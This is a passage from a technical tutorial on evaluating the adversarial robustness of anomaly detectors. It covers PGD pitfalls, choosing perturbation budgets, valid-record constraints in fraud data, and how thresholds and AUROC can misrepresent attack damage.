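where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of r. If the model reconstructs x perfectly, r(x) is zero, and so is the whole gradient. The point is the bottom of a valley, and at the bottom the ground is flat.

In the sensor example, the squared score is (x₁ − x₂)²/2 and its gradient is (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, so PGD started there never moves, whatever the budget, and the evaluator records a normal input that seems impossible to attack. The L2 step also divides zero by zero, which can fill the input with invalid numbers. A random start fixes this. From (1.03, 0.99), for example, the gradient is (0.04, −0.04), and each signed step moves the readings further apart until they reach the edge of the budget.

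Taking the square root doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues' detector uses an unsquared norm, as does the autoencoder score in Cao and colleagues' attack. At a perfect fit, such a score has a sharp corner instead of a flat bottom, so its gradient doesn't exist there, and the value the attack receives depends on the software's convention. Everywhere else, squaring doesn't change the direction of a PGD step, because it only multiplies the gradient by a positive number, and both step rules discard the gradient's length.

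Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, faced the same problem with encoders, which are networks that turn inputs into features for other programs to use. Their attack pushes the features away from their clean values. The distance between the two is smallest at the clean input, so their one-step attack adds a small perturbation "to ensure non-zero gradient" and their PGD starts from random noise.

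Real autoencoders rarely reconstruct a test image perfectly, so attacks that start from the clean image still work on them. Such attacks are most likely to fail on PCA and on small tables of nearly regular data, where an input may lie exactly on the surface the model has learned.

For PCA, false-positive attacks are also harder to optimise, because the squared error is a convex function of the input. A false-negative attack minimises this error, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so PGD with small enough steps can get arbitrarily close to the lowest score in the budget. A false-positive attack maximises the error. Within an L∞ budget, the highest score is always at a corner of the allowed region, but PGD can stop at a corner with a lower score. Running the attack from several random starts and keeping the best result reduces this risk. According to *Minimally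 distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained for robustness.

### Why the same budget does more in high dimension

An image has far more features than the two-sensor system, and under an L∞ budget every one of them can move. For a linear score, the effect is easy to calculate. Let s(x) = w · x + b, with one weight per feature. A perturbation δ changes the score by

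w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

No entry of δ may exceed ε in size, so each term is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum in every term at once by giving δᵢ the same sign as wᵢ, which is exactly what FGSM does. The largest possible change is therefore

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights. If the average size of a weight stays the same, the change grows in proportion to the number of features, although no single feature changes by more than ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses this argument to show that even a simple linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions.

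As features are added, the scores of normal inputs also spread out, but more slowly than the largest change an attacker can make under an L∞ budget. If the features vary independently, each with standard deviation 1, the standard deviation of a linear score is the L2 norm of its weights, and the largest change is the budget times their L1 norm. With n weights of equal size, the L1 norm is √n times the L2 norm. A budget of 0.01 can then move the score by up to 0.1 standard deviations when there are 100 features, and by up to 3.9 when there are 150,528, the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Strong correlations between features, such as those between neighbouring pixels, can change this comparison in either direction.

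The sensor example gives the same result. Suppose the score is again the distance from a flat surface, with n features that all count equally, and an anomaly again scores 1.414 against a threshold of 0.9. The attacker must lower the score by 0.514, which takes an L∞ budget of 0.514/√n. That is 0.364 for two features, as before, 0.051 for 100, and 0.0013 for the colour image, or about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 budget needed is 0.514 in every case, because an L2 budget of ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₂, and ‖w‖₂ = 1 here. Results for different numbers of features are therefore hard to compare at a fixed L∞ budget.

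For the same reason, a detector can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack, so noise is a poor substitute for an attack. If each feature moves up or down by ε at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of ε‖w‖₂. For the image, a coordinated change of the same size per pixel moves the score 388 times as far.

Extra features help the attacker only if the score depends on them. In the pump example, where the score was the square of the second reading, adding readings that the model reconstructs perfectly would not help.

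Researchers dispute how far the linear argument explains the weakness of real networks. It assumes that a network is close to linear between the clean input and the attacked one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on piecewise-linear networks and found that a clean input and its FGSM version usually lie on different linear pieces. The networks were even less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. So ε‖∇s(x)‖₁ is a reasonable first estimate of how far a small budget can move a neural network's score, but measuring the actual change requires running the attack.

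### Autoencoders that rebuild points far from the data

For reconstruction scores, the region with low scores can extend far beyond the normal data, as it did for the pump. In the sensor example, the anomaly (100, 98) needs the same L∞ budget of 0.364 as (2, 0), even if no normal reading was ever above 5. The attacker only needs to move the anomaly to a point that the model reconstructs well, whether or not that point resembles normal data.

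Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that PCA has points with low reconstruction error at any distance from the training data, because the flat surface onto which it projects inputs extends infinitely. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum learns the same surface, so it has the same flaw.

Bouman and Heskes prove that autoencoders with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and are linear for positive ones, can reconstruct points far from the training data well when that data lies along a diagonal line, like that of the two sensors. They also explain how this can happen in general. Beyond the edge of the data, moving further out may not switch any more units on or off. The network is then linear from there on, and can keep reconstructing points well in some directions. Small autoencoders trained on artificial two-dimensional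 data had areas of low reconstruction error outside the data. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated less, but one trained on two clusters had a band of low error between them.

Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They decoded a grid of codes, searched for images that the network reconstructs well, and found one that shares some features with the digits but resembles none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. A second model, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

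Whether the flaw appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting parameters. In some runs, an area of low error vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. The search that produced these images had no starting anomaly and no perturbation budget, so they are weak evidence of how many real anomalies a small perturbation could hide. They are better treated as a separate test of whether the detector accepts things it should obviously reject.

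A grid search is impractical for codes with more than a few numbers, so Bouman and Heskes suggest using PGD instead. PGD adjusts the code to lower the reconstruction error of the decoded image. The search also needs a rule that keeps the image away from the training data, because otherwise the easiest solution is a normal image.

### Nearest neighbours and other minima

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input to the closest stored example. At almost every point, a single example is closest, and the score's gradient is the gradient of the distance to that example. The gradient jumps when a different example becomes the closest.

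This mostly hinders false-positive attacks, because the attacker has to move away from all the stored examples at once. Suppose a detector has one feature, two stored examples at 0 and 2, and a threshold of 1.5. A normal input at 1.2 is closest to 2, so PGD moves it left. At 1 the two examples are equally far away and the score is 1. Any further step left brings the input closer to 0, so the attack stops there without raising an alarm. With a budget of 3, the attacker could instead have moved right, past 2 to 4.2, for a score of 2.2. A random start within the budget falls outside the interval between the two examples two times in three, and from there PGD raises the alarm.

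*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* treats the gradient of a nearest-neighbour score as too noisy to use. Its detector splits an image into 1,024 patches, measures how far each patch's features are from the closest stored patch, and averages the largest 1% of these distances. The attack trains a small network, DistanceProbe, to predict the patch distances from the features, and runs PGD on the predictions. With four stored images per product, 20 PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack lowered the AUROC on the MVTec AD product photographs from 97.5% to 25.8%.

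Other results suggest that the direct gradient is good enough, and perhaps better. Cao and colleagues attacked SPADE, another nearest-neighbour detector, through its own score. A budget of 2/255 cut its average AUROC on the same dataset from 85.4% to 0%. In *PatchGuard*, 1,000 steps at 8/255 cut the AUROC of PatchCore, also a nearest-neighbour detector, from 99.1% to 3.9%. These detectors use different feature networks and many more stored images, so the results are only roughly comparable, but the attack through DistanceProbe may well understate the damage an attacker can do.

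There are two plausible reasons. First, DistanceProbe trains only on normal images, so it has to extrapolate to defective patches. Second, the attack changes the average prediction over all normal patches and all defective ones, while the detector's decision on the image depends on about ten patches. An evaluator can avoid the question by running both attacks, scoring the results with the real detector, and keeping whichever result is worse for the detector on each input.

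### Maxima over an anomaly map

Many image detectors compute a map of scores, one per pixel or patch, and use the maximum as the score for the whole image. This makes false negatives harder to cause than false positives, because hiding a defect requires lowering every entry that exceeds the threshold, while a false alarm requires raising only one entry above it. The gradient of the maximum depends only on the largest entry, so PGD lowers that entry until another becomes the largest, then switches to the new one, and may raise entries it had already lowered.

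A common remedy is to attack a smooth stand-in for the maximum, such as

(1/t) log Σ exp(t · aⱼ), summed over the entries aⱼ of the map

The log-sum-exp approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most log(n)/t for n entries. With 1,024 patches and t = 10, the gap is at most 0.7. All the high entries contribute to the approximation's gradient, so the attack can lower them together. A larger t gives a closer match but makes the gradient jump between entries again. The reported score should use the detector's own maximum, whichever approximation the attack uses.

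The same issue arises in time series when a detector takes the highest score over a period. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) studies two such detectors on recordings from 17 sensor channels. Because the maximum isn't smooth, the study uses gradient-based estimates only to rank possible manipulations, then checks the ranking by running attacks of finite size.

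### Scores that change from run to run

Some detectors add randomness when they score an input, so the same image gets a slightly different score, and a different gradient, each time. A perturbation optimized for one random draw may have little effect on the next. The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average score by averaging the gradient over several draws at every step.

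Cao and colleagues tested this on their own detector, AdvRAD, which adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained for that purpose), and scores the difference from the original. On the ViSA product photographs, averaging over 20 draws lowered the mean attacked AUROC from 81.3% to 73.9% under an L∞ budget of 2/255. Some products had larger drops. For cashews, the AUROC fell from 72.4% to 51.2%, close to guessing. Under an L2 budget of 0.2, a much tighter limit for these images, averaging changed the AUROC by less than one point.

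Averaging does not always strengthen an attack. The defended detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* shifts each image by random amounts before scoring it. An attack that averaged over 10 shifts lowered the detector's AUROC on MVTec AD from 76.2% to 67.1%, but on VisA the AUROC was slightly higher under this attack (62.5%) than under plain PGD (61.8%).

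Randomness can also make the attack store the wrong point as its best, because with one draw per step a point may score well by chance. It is safer to compare points by their average score over several draws, then measure the final result on fresh draws.

### Trees

PGD doesn't work on an isolation forest, a popular detector for tables of numbers, because the gradient of its score is zero almost everywhere. The forest splits the training data at random on single features and gives a high score to inputs that can be isolated with only a few splits. The score depends only on which side of each split the input falls, so a small change that crosses no split leaves it the same. Starting from a random point doesn't help, because the gradient is almost always zero there too. If the attacked AUROC equals the clean AUROC, this shows only that PGD had no gradient to follow.

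Estimating the gradient from score queries fails in the same way when the changes are tiny. A white-box attacker can instead read the split positions from the trees, move one feature at a time just past a nearby split, and keep the changes that help. An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the forest's scores, run PGD on the network, and score the resulting inputs with the forest.

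## Choosing a budget that makes the attack meaningful

An attack is meaningless if its perturbation budget ε is too small or too large. If ε is too small, no permitted change can move any input across the threshold, so every detector passes the test. If ε is too large, the attacker can turn an anomaly into a truly normal input, for which a low score is correct.

The two-sensor detector has both limits. The anomaly (2, 0) needs an L∞ budget of 0.364 to pass. With a budget of 1, the attacker can move it to (1, 1), where the sensors agree perfectly and the point is no longer an anomaly. Only budgets between these two values can reveal an anomaly that the detector should have caught.

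No value of ε suits every detector, but an evaluator can find the useful range as follows:

1. Fix the units and the norm.
2. Measure how far the anomalies lie from normal data in those units.
3. Measure how much normal inputs vary without any attack.
4. Run the attack at a series of budgets, from zero to beyond the distance found in step 2.
5. Report the whole curve, with that distance and the natural variation marked on it.

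### Units and norm

A budget of 0.1 is meaningless until the evaluator states its unit. For tables of numbers, evaluators usually standardise each feature by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.1 then permits a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. This puts dollars and seconds on a common scale, but the scale reflects how much each feature varies in the data, which may have little to do with how much an attacker can change it.

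If most card payments are around $50 but a few very large ones raise the standard deviation to $2,000, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations lets the attacker add or subtract $200, which could turn a $50 payment into one of −$150. If a valve is almost always fully open, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), the same budget lets the attacker move it by only 0.001, and closing it would take a budget of 100. A separate limit for each feature, |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, avoids both problems. PGD only has to clip each δᵢ to its own limit and scale that feature's step size in proportion to εᵢ.

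Percentages are no safer, because they depend on the scale's zero point. A rise from 20 to 22 degrees Celsius is a 10% change in Celsius but a 0.7% change in kelvin.

The choice of norm also affects comparisons across datasets. If an anomaly differs from normal data by 2 units in every feature, its L∞ distance is 2 however many features there are, but its L2 distance is 2.8 with two features and 20 with 100. An evaluator who compares detectors across datasets with different numbers of features should therefore state the distance from anomalies to normal data in the same norm as the budget.

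### How far anomalies are from normal data

The distance from an anomaly to the closest normal example gives a first estimate of how large a change would make the anomaly normal. It is worth computing for every anomaly in the test set, because those closest to normal data are the first to become normal as the budget grows. If a tenth of the anomalies lie within 0.5 of a normal example, up to a tenth of all anomalies may go undetected at a budget of 0.5 because they have become normal.

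Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from a water network. A cyberattack cuts off the supply to an area by closing valves. The attacker could disguise it by altering the valve settings until the detector accepts them, but if the alteration opens the valves, the water flows again. Common measures of robustness would still count this as a successful evasion. (The example assumes that the data record what the valves really do. If the attacker only forges the readings, the valves stay closed and the label doesn't change.)

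To check whether an attack has removed the anomaly itself, an evaluator can train several extra models, called support models, on the same data. If all the models agree that an attacked sample is normal, the evaluator discards it as harmless. If at least one disagrees, the sample counts as a real evasion. Perales Gómez and colleagues tried this on a simulated chemical plant with two neural networks that process readings over time. Fooling the recurrent network took an average change of 60% of the size of the original sample, and fooling the convolutional network took 111%. Changes that large could easily remove the anomaly, so a check like this is necessary.

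The check can fail because perturbations often transfer between models, and all the support models may then accept a sample that is still harmful. The evaluator would discard a real miss, and the detector would look more robust than it is. A rule taken from the process itself, such as "the valve stays closed", is safer where one exists.

### Natural variation

The amount by which repeated measurements of the same thing naturally vary is a good smallest budget to start a series from, because changing each feature by that much is unlikely to alter the true label. For example, two photographs of the same capsule have slightly different pixel values, and readings from a sensor on an idle pump fluctuate around the true value.

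Such a budget may still be large enough to do damage, because an attacker coordinates the changes to different features. The linear estimate of how far the score can move, ε‖∇s(x)‖₁, is a better guide to whether a budget is too small. If this estimate is 0.01 and every anomaly scores at least 5 above the threshold, an attack with that budget will probably fail, although only running it can confirm this.

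### A test with a known answer

Li and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data with known distributions, so one can calculate the right budget exactly. The detector, TCCM (time-conditioned contraction matching), trains a network f on normal data to output −x when it receives x. The network also receives a time value, which stays fixed during scoring. The anomaly score is the length of f(x) + x, which should be near zero for normal inputs and larger for anomalies. They also prove a limit on how quickly the score can change, and they ran the attack to check robustness in practice.

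The design was as follows:

- **Normal data** come in equal shares from three clusters, centred at −3, 0 and 3 in every coordinate.
- **Anomalies** come in equal shares from two clusters, centred at −9 and 9 in every coordinate.
- **Spread:** within each cluster, the coordinates vary independently with a variance of 1.
- **Size:** the data have 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. There are 5,000 normal points for training, and 4,000 normal points and 1,000 anomalies for testing.
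- **Attack:** PGD runs on the standardised data with L∞ budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 3.0. Each step has size 0.01, and there are at most 200ε steps, so between 20 and 600.
- **Repeats:** five runs with different random seeds.

Li and colleagues follow the general approach of *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* and add the reverse attack on normal inputs. They point out that the attacks become trivial unless the budget is limited, and that 3.0 is a substantial shift for standardised data.

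In the false-negative attack, AUROC and AUPRC stayed at 100% for every budget and number of dimensions. In the false-positive attack, both stayed high, particularly up to a budget of about 1, but declined slightly in 100 dimensions. Li and colleagues conclude that the perturbations cannot disguise anomalies as normal data.

The design of the test contradicts that conclusion at the larger budgets. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it needs only the published settings:

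1. **The standard deviation.** The scaling uses the normal training data, whose average is 0. The variance of a coordinate is the variance within a cluster plus the variance of the three centres: 1 + (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 7. The standard deviation is therefore √7, or about 2.65.
2. **The gap.** The distance from 9 to 3 is 6 in the original units. Dividing by √7 gives 2.27 standardised units.
3. **The attack.** The attacker subtracts 6 from every coordinate of an anomaly in the upper cluster and adds 6 to every coordinate of one in the lower cluster. This takes an L∞ budget of 2.27. All the clusters have the same shape, so the shifted anomalies have exactly the same distribution as the two outer normal clusters.
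4. **The AUROC.** Compare a random shifted anomaly with a random normal input. Two times in three, the normal input comes from an outer cluster, so both have the same distribution and the anomaly scores higher half the time. One time in three, the normal input comes from the central cluster, and the anomaly can at best always score higher.

The highest possible AUROC is therefore

(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1) = 2/3

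This ceiling of 66.7% applies to every detector. With 4,000 normal points and 1,000 anomalies, chance would typically move the measured value by about one percentage point. AUPRC also has a ceiling, of about 27%, because even a detector that ranked both outer clusters above the central one would have about 2,667 normal inputs mixed in with the 1,000 anomalies.

Eight of the 30 budgets, from 2.3 to 3.0, are above the gap. At each of them, a simple attack would have reduced AUROC from 100% to 66.7% or less, but PGD didn't find it. The reported 100% is therefore not evidence that TCCM is robust at those budgets. PGD's failure can't be due to too few steps, because at a budget of 2.3 it could take 460 steps of 0.01, which add up to about twice the distance it needed to cover.

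A stronger attack wouldn't make those eight budgets useful for judging the detector, since the shifted anomalies are normal data by any reasonable definition. But PGD's failure also weakens the results at smaller budgets. If PGD missed an attack that was certain to work, it may have missed others that required less change. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that TCCM is robust to small perturbations, though it may well be.

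Below 2.27, the plain shift stops short of the normal clusters, and the ceiling depends on the number of dimensions d. In the original units, the shortfall is 6 − 2.65ε per coordinate, which puts the cluster centres at a straight-line distance of

D = (6 − 2.65ε)√d

The highest AUROC any score can achieve in separating two such clusters is Φ(D/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The design is symmetric around zero, so the best possible score treats the upper and lower clusters alike, which gives an overall ceiling of 1/3 + (2/3)Φ(D/√2). The table shows this ceiling in percent.

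| Budget | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.5 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2.0 | 84.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| 2.27 or more | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

So in two dimensions, PGD already missed an available attack at a budget of 2.0. These upper limits apply only to the plain shift, and an attacker who adapts the change to each anomaly might do more damage.

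The calculation depends on the data being scaled as described. If the scaling had used the training and test data together, anomalies included, the standard deviation would be 3.81 and the gap only 1.58, so the ceiling would apply at an even smaller budget. If the attack had run on the original, unscaled data, the largest budget would have covered only half the gap, and an AUROC close to 100% would not be surprising. A plot with the gap marked on its horizontal axis would have made either mistake easy to notice.

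### What the same test shows about noise and distance

The false-positive attack has the same ceiling. With a budget of 2.27 or more, the attacker can move the two outer normal clusters outwards onto the anomalies, which again limits AUROC to 66.7%. But the alarms would then be correct, because the normal inputs have become anomalies.

The label becomes doubtful well before that. A budget of 1 is one standard deviation, a figure inflated by the distances between the clusters. Within a cluster, the standard deviation is only 0.38 standardised units, so a budget of 1 can move each coordinate by 2.65 times the natural variation of its cluster. In two dimensions, it can take a point from the centre of the upper normal cluster to (5.65, 5.65) in the original units. Only about one normal point in 1,100 lies that far from its cluster's centre, so an alarm there is hardly a mistake. Li and colleagues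 take the result to show that the detector ignores meaningless variation, but a budget near 0.38 would test that better.

Distances to individual examples can also mislead. The clusters in this test are 2.27 standardised units apart in both two and 100 dimensions. In two dimensions, a typical anomaly is about 1.5 units from its nearest training point, because a few normal points stray towards the anomalies. In 100 dimensions, that distance is about 3.1, because an anomaly and a normal point almost always differ by much more than 6 original units in at least one coordinate. An evaluator who relied on the 3.1 figure would wrongly conclude that even a budget of 3.0 was too small to make an anomaly normal.

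An anomaly becomes normal once it reaches the region where normal data occur, even if it doesn't land on a stored example. A simple check is to measure how far normal points are from their own nearest neighbours. In 100 dimensions this distance is about 1, so a large part of the 3.1 is ordinary scatter.

### Sweeping the budget

A series of budgets should start at zero, to confirm that the attack code reproduces the clean result, and continue past the gap. Damage is unavoidable beyond the gap, so if the curve stays flat there, the attack is not working properly and its results at smaller budgets are not trustworthy either.

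An ideal attack never does less damage with a larger budget, since the larger budget permits everything the smaller one does. PGD can do less damage because it can get stuck at a poor solution. To prevent this drop, the evaluator can run the attack twice at each budget, once from a fresh start and once from the best point found at the previous, smaller budget, and keep the better result.

The steps need to grow in size or number with the budget ε. Li and colleagues kept the step size fixed and increased the number of steps, so that the total possible movement was always 2ε. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead kept the number of steps N fixed and set the step size to 2.5ε/N. With a budget of 8/255, the step size is 2/255 for 10 steps and 0.2/255 for 100.

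At a fixed threshold, every anomaly that the detector catches has a smallest budget at which it would pass. The increase in the miss rate between a budget of zero and ε is the share of anomalies whose smallest budget is ε or less. Dividing an anomaly's smallest budget by its distance to normal data gives a unitless ratio. A ratio of 0.1 means that covering a tenth of the distance was enough to fool the detector, while a ratio near 1 means that the attacker nearly had to remove the anomaly. In Li and colleagues' test, a budget of 1 is 44% of the gap.

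Curves also show when the ranking of detectors depends on the budget. Suppose one detector's AUROC falls from 95% without an attack to 90% at 2/255 and 10% at 8/255, while another's falls from 85% to 80% and 60% at the same budgets. The first detector is better at 2/255 and the second is better at 8/255, so a table covering only one of these budgets would not show the reversal. Azizmalayeri and colleagues plot such curves for several detectors, with separate panels for attacks on normal inputs, on outliers and on both.

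### Budgets for images

The two most common L∞ budgets in the image studies discussed so far are 2/255 and 8/255. The first lets each colour value move by up to 0.8% of its range and the second by up to 3.1%. Cao and colleagues use 2/255 for photographs of industrial products, while *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* uses 8/255 for the same kind of images.

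On CIFAR-10, Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue for a budget of 8/255, which they say doesn't visibly alter what an image shows. They criticise earlier work for using budgets as small as 1/255 to protect accuracy on clean images. When they raised the budget and attacked the detectors' own scores, almost all the earlier defences did worse than guessing.

That argument is convincing when the anomaly is a whole object, such as a truck among pictures of birds, but less so when it is a faint defect. If a stain is only 6 brightness steps darker than the surface around it, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker erase it, and the photograph then shows a flawless product. A scratch that is 60 steps darker would remain visible. An evaluator can compare the budget with the contrast of each defect and report the faint ones separately. Lo and colleagues' budget of 25/255 makes sense for handwritten digits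 because those images are mostly pure black and white, and so have high contrast.

A large budget can also hide differences between detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector SPADE already has an AUROC of 0% at 2/255, so a test at 8/255 adds nothing. For undefended detectors, smaller budgets are more informative, but ordinary image files cannot store changes of less than 1/255. Only an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network can use a budget of 0.5/255. For any other attacker, the evaluator should round the attacked image to whole brightness steps, check that it is still within the budget, and score it again.

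Clipping to the valid range of pixel values limits the attacker further. When a product is photographed against a pure black background, the attacker can only brighten the background pixels, which halves the range of possible changes to each one.

### Valid changes in tables and sensor data

Keeping pixel values within a range is usually enough to keep an image valid, but records in a table must follow many other rules. For example, a payment cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rules affect an attack. It tested supervised models, which train on labelled fraud or loan defaults, so its error rates don't carry over to unsupervised detectors, though the same rules about valid records apply.

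The L∞ budget was 0.1 after preprocessing, which standardises the numerical features and represents each category as a set of zeros and ones. Zeng and colleagues describe this budget as a stress test, not a model of what an attack would cost, and suggest that future work should use budgets in money or attacker profit. They ran a variant of PGD for ten steps in four ways:

- **Unrestricted:** the attack ignores the rules.
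- **Filtered:** the evaluator runs the unrestricted attack, then discards invalid records.
- **Repaired:** after each step, the attack changes the record to satisfy certain rules.
- **Repaired and masked:** the attack also leaves alone any feature that a real attacker could not change, such as a credit bureau's records.

One of the repairs concerns loans. If a borrower takes out a loan of size A at a monthly interest rate r for t months, the monthly payment must be

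A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

The monthly payment on a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months is $332.14. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,500, the repair changes the payment to $315.54. Without the repair, the record would be inconsistent, and a simple check could reject it before it reached the model.

The table gives the AUPRC in percent for an undefended neural network, followed by the number of test records whose prediction the attack changed while keeping the record valid. All figures are averages over three runs.

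| Attack | Lending Club (loan defaults) | IEEE-CIS (online fraud) | Sparkov (simulated card fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 43.3 | 62.6 |
| Unrestricted | 10.5; 3.7 records | 7.5; 0 records | 0.5; 0 records |
| Filtered | 30.6; 3.7 records | 43.3; 0 records | 62.6; 0 records |
| Repaired | 10.5; 2,071.0 records | 7.9; 93.7 records | 44.0; 17.0 records |
| Repaired and masked | 10.5; 2,832.3 records | 41.2; 4.3 records | 50.1; 13.0 records |

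On Lending Club, an attack constrained to produce valid records from the start does as much damage as an unrestricted one. Filtering out invalid records after an unrestricted attack makes it look almost harmless, with an AUPRC of 30.6% against 30.8% on clean data. The unrestricted attack is not designed to produce valid records, so the few that pass the filter are weak evidence about the model.

Masking removed most of the damage on IEEE-CIS, because the model relied heavily on features that the attacker could not change. It had the opposite effect on Lending Club, where it increased the number of valid changes. The share of valid records there rose from 77.6% to 100%, because the repairs had not covered every rule. An evaluator who wants to know what a borrower could do should therefore give most weight to the last row.

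Filtering can reverse the ranking of models. Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which needs only query access to the model, on three types of model. On IEEE-CIS without filtering, the neural network had the highest AUPRC, at 10.9%, and the tree-based model XGBoost had the lowest, at 3.7%. After filtering, XGBoost had the highest, at 54.8%, and the neural network had the lowest, at 43.2%.

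A budget of 0.1 is too small to change a category, even where it is large for the numerical features. Changing one category to another means changing a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1, which takes a budget of 1. At 0.1, the attack can lower the 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1. The repair then sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, which always restores the original category. If the attacker can choose a different category, the evaluator should try each permitted one in turn, run PGD on the numerical features, and limit the number of category changes separately.

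Repairs can also push a record over the budget. In *FraudBench*, the repair comes after the projection, so the recalculated loan payment may change by more than 0.1. The evaluator should check the finished record against both the rules and the budget, and make the change smaller if the record fails either check.

Some datasets make these checks impossible. One of the four datasets in *FraudBench* contains card payments whose features are mostly anonymous combinations of the original ones. Nobody can tell from these features whether an attacked record describes a possible payment, so a budget measured in them has no practical meaning.

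Sensor data have similar rules. Perales Gómez and colleagues mention discrete values, timestamps and readings that have to be consistent with each other. For instance, a tank's level should rise only if more water flows in than out, and water should not flow through a closed valve. If a reading breaks such a rule, the plant may discard it as corrupt, and then a low anomaly score doesn't help the attacker. For a false-positive attack, the evaluator also needs to know what happens to discarded readings, because if the plant sends an engineer to investigate each one, an attacker can waste the staff's time without fooling the detector.

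## Measuring the damage: error rates at a fixed threshold, AUROC and AUPRC

Each test input has two anomaly scores, one from before the attack and one from after it. Results tables summarize these scores with a few metrics, and the same attack can look disastrous or mild depending on which metrics are chosen. An artificial example, in which every figure follows from the Gaussian distribution, shows why.

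Suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, those of anomalies follow a Gaussian with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.645, the false-positive rate is 5% and the false-negative rate is 8.8%. The AUROC is

Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two means and Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent scores. With d = 3, the AUROC is 98.3%.

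### Two attacks with the same AUROC

Suppose a false-negative attack lowers every anomaly's score by 1.5, and a false-positive attack raises every normal input's score by 1.5. The threshold stays at 1.645.

| Measure (%) | No attack | Anomalies attacked | Normal inputs attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5.0 | 5.0 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| False-negative rate | 8.8 | 55.8 | 8.8 | 55.8 |
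| AUROC | 98.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 50.0 |

Either attack alone shrinks the distance between the means from 3 to 1.5, so the AUROC is 85.6% in both cases. But at the fixed threshold, one attack hides more than half of the anomalies without adding false alarms, while the other causes false alarms on 44% of normal inputs without hiding any anomalies. An evaluation has to report the two attacks separately because the AUROC alone doesn't show whether an attack causes misses or false alarms.

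Labelling each AUROC with the side the attacker changed shows which error rose, but not by how much, because that depends on the threshold. If the operator had chosen a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would be 2.326. The false-negative attack would raise the miss rate from 25.0% to 79.6%, but the fall in AUROC would be unchanged.

### Freezing the threshold

Before running any attack, the evaluator should set the threshold on normal data used for neither training nor testing, then apply it unchanged to clean and attacked inputs. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, set theirs at the detector's highest error on normal validation data. This method needs no anomalies, but the highest error tends to rise with the size of the validation set. In the Gaussian example, the highest of 1,000 normal scores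 is typically about 3.2, and a threshold there misses 58% of anomalies without any attack. The highest of 10,000 is about 3.8, and a threshold there misses 79%. A percentile, such as the score that 5% of normal inputs exceed, does not keep rising as the sample grows.

Refitting the threshold after the false-positive attack replaces false positives with false negatives. The attack leaves normal scores with a mean of 1.5, so restoring a false-positive rate of 5% requires a threshold of 3.145. The anomalies still have a mean of 3, and 55.8% of them now fall below the threshold, although the attack did not change them. A table that gave only the refitted results would show the same error rates as for an attack on the anomalies.

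An operator flooded with false alarms may also refit the threshold, so the refitted result is worth reporting as a separate, labelled scenario. If the refitted threshold of 3.145 stays in place after the flood stops, only 0.08% of unattacked normal inputs raise an alarm, so the operator has no obvious reason to notice that the detector now misses most anomalies.

Evaluators also need to freeze the constants used for scaling, because recomputing them can shift the effective threshold even if its number stays the same. The detectors that Xaviar and Ardakanian attacked standardise each sensor's error by subtracting its median over time and dividing by its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. If an evaluator recomputes that median on attacked data, it rises along with the normal scores, and subtracting it cancels the attack. In the Gaussian example, the false-positive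 rate would return to about 5% and the misses would rise to about 56%, even though the threshold would still be set at 1.645.

### Why attacked AUROC can fall to zero

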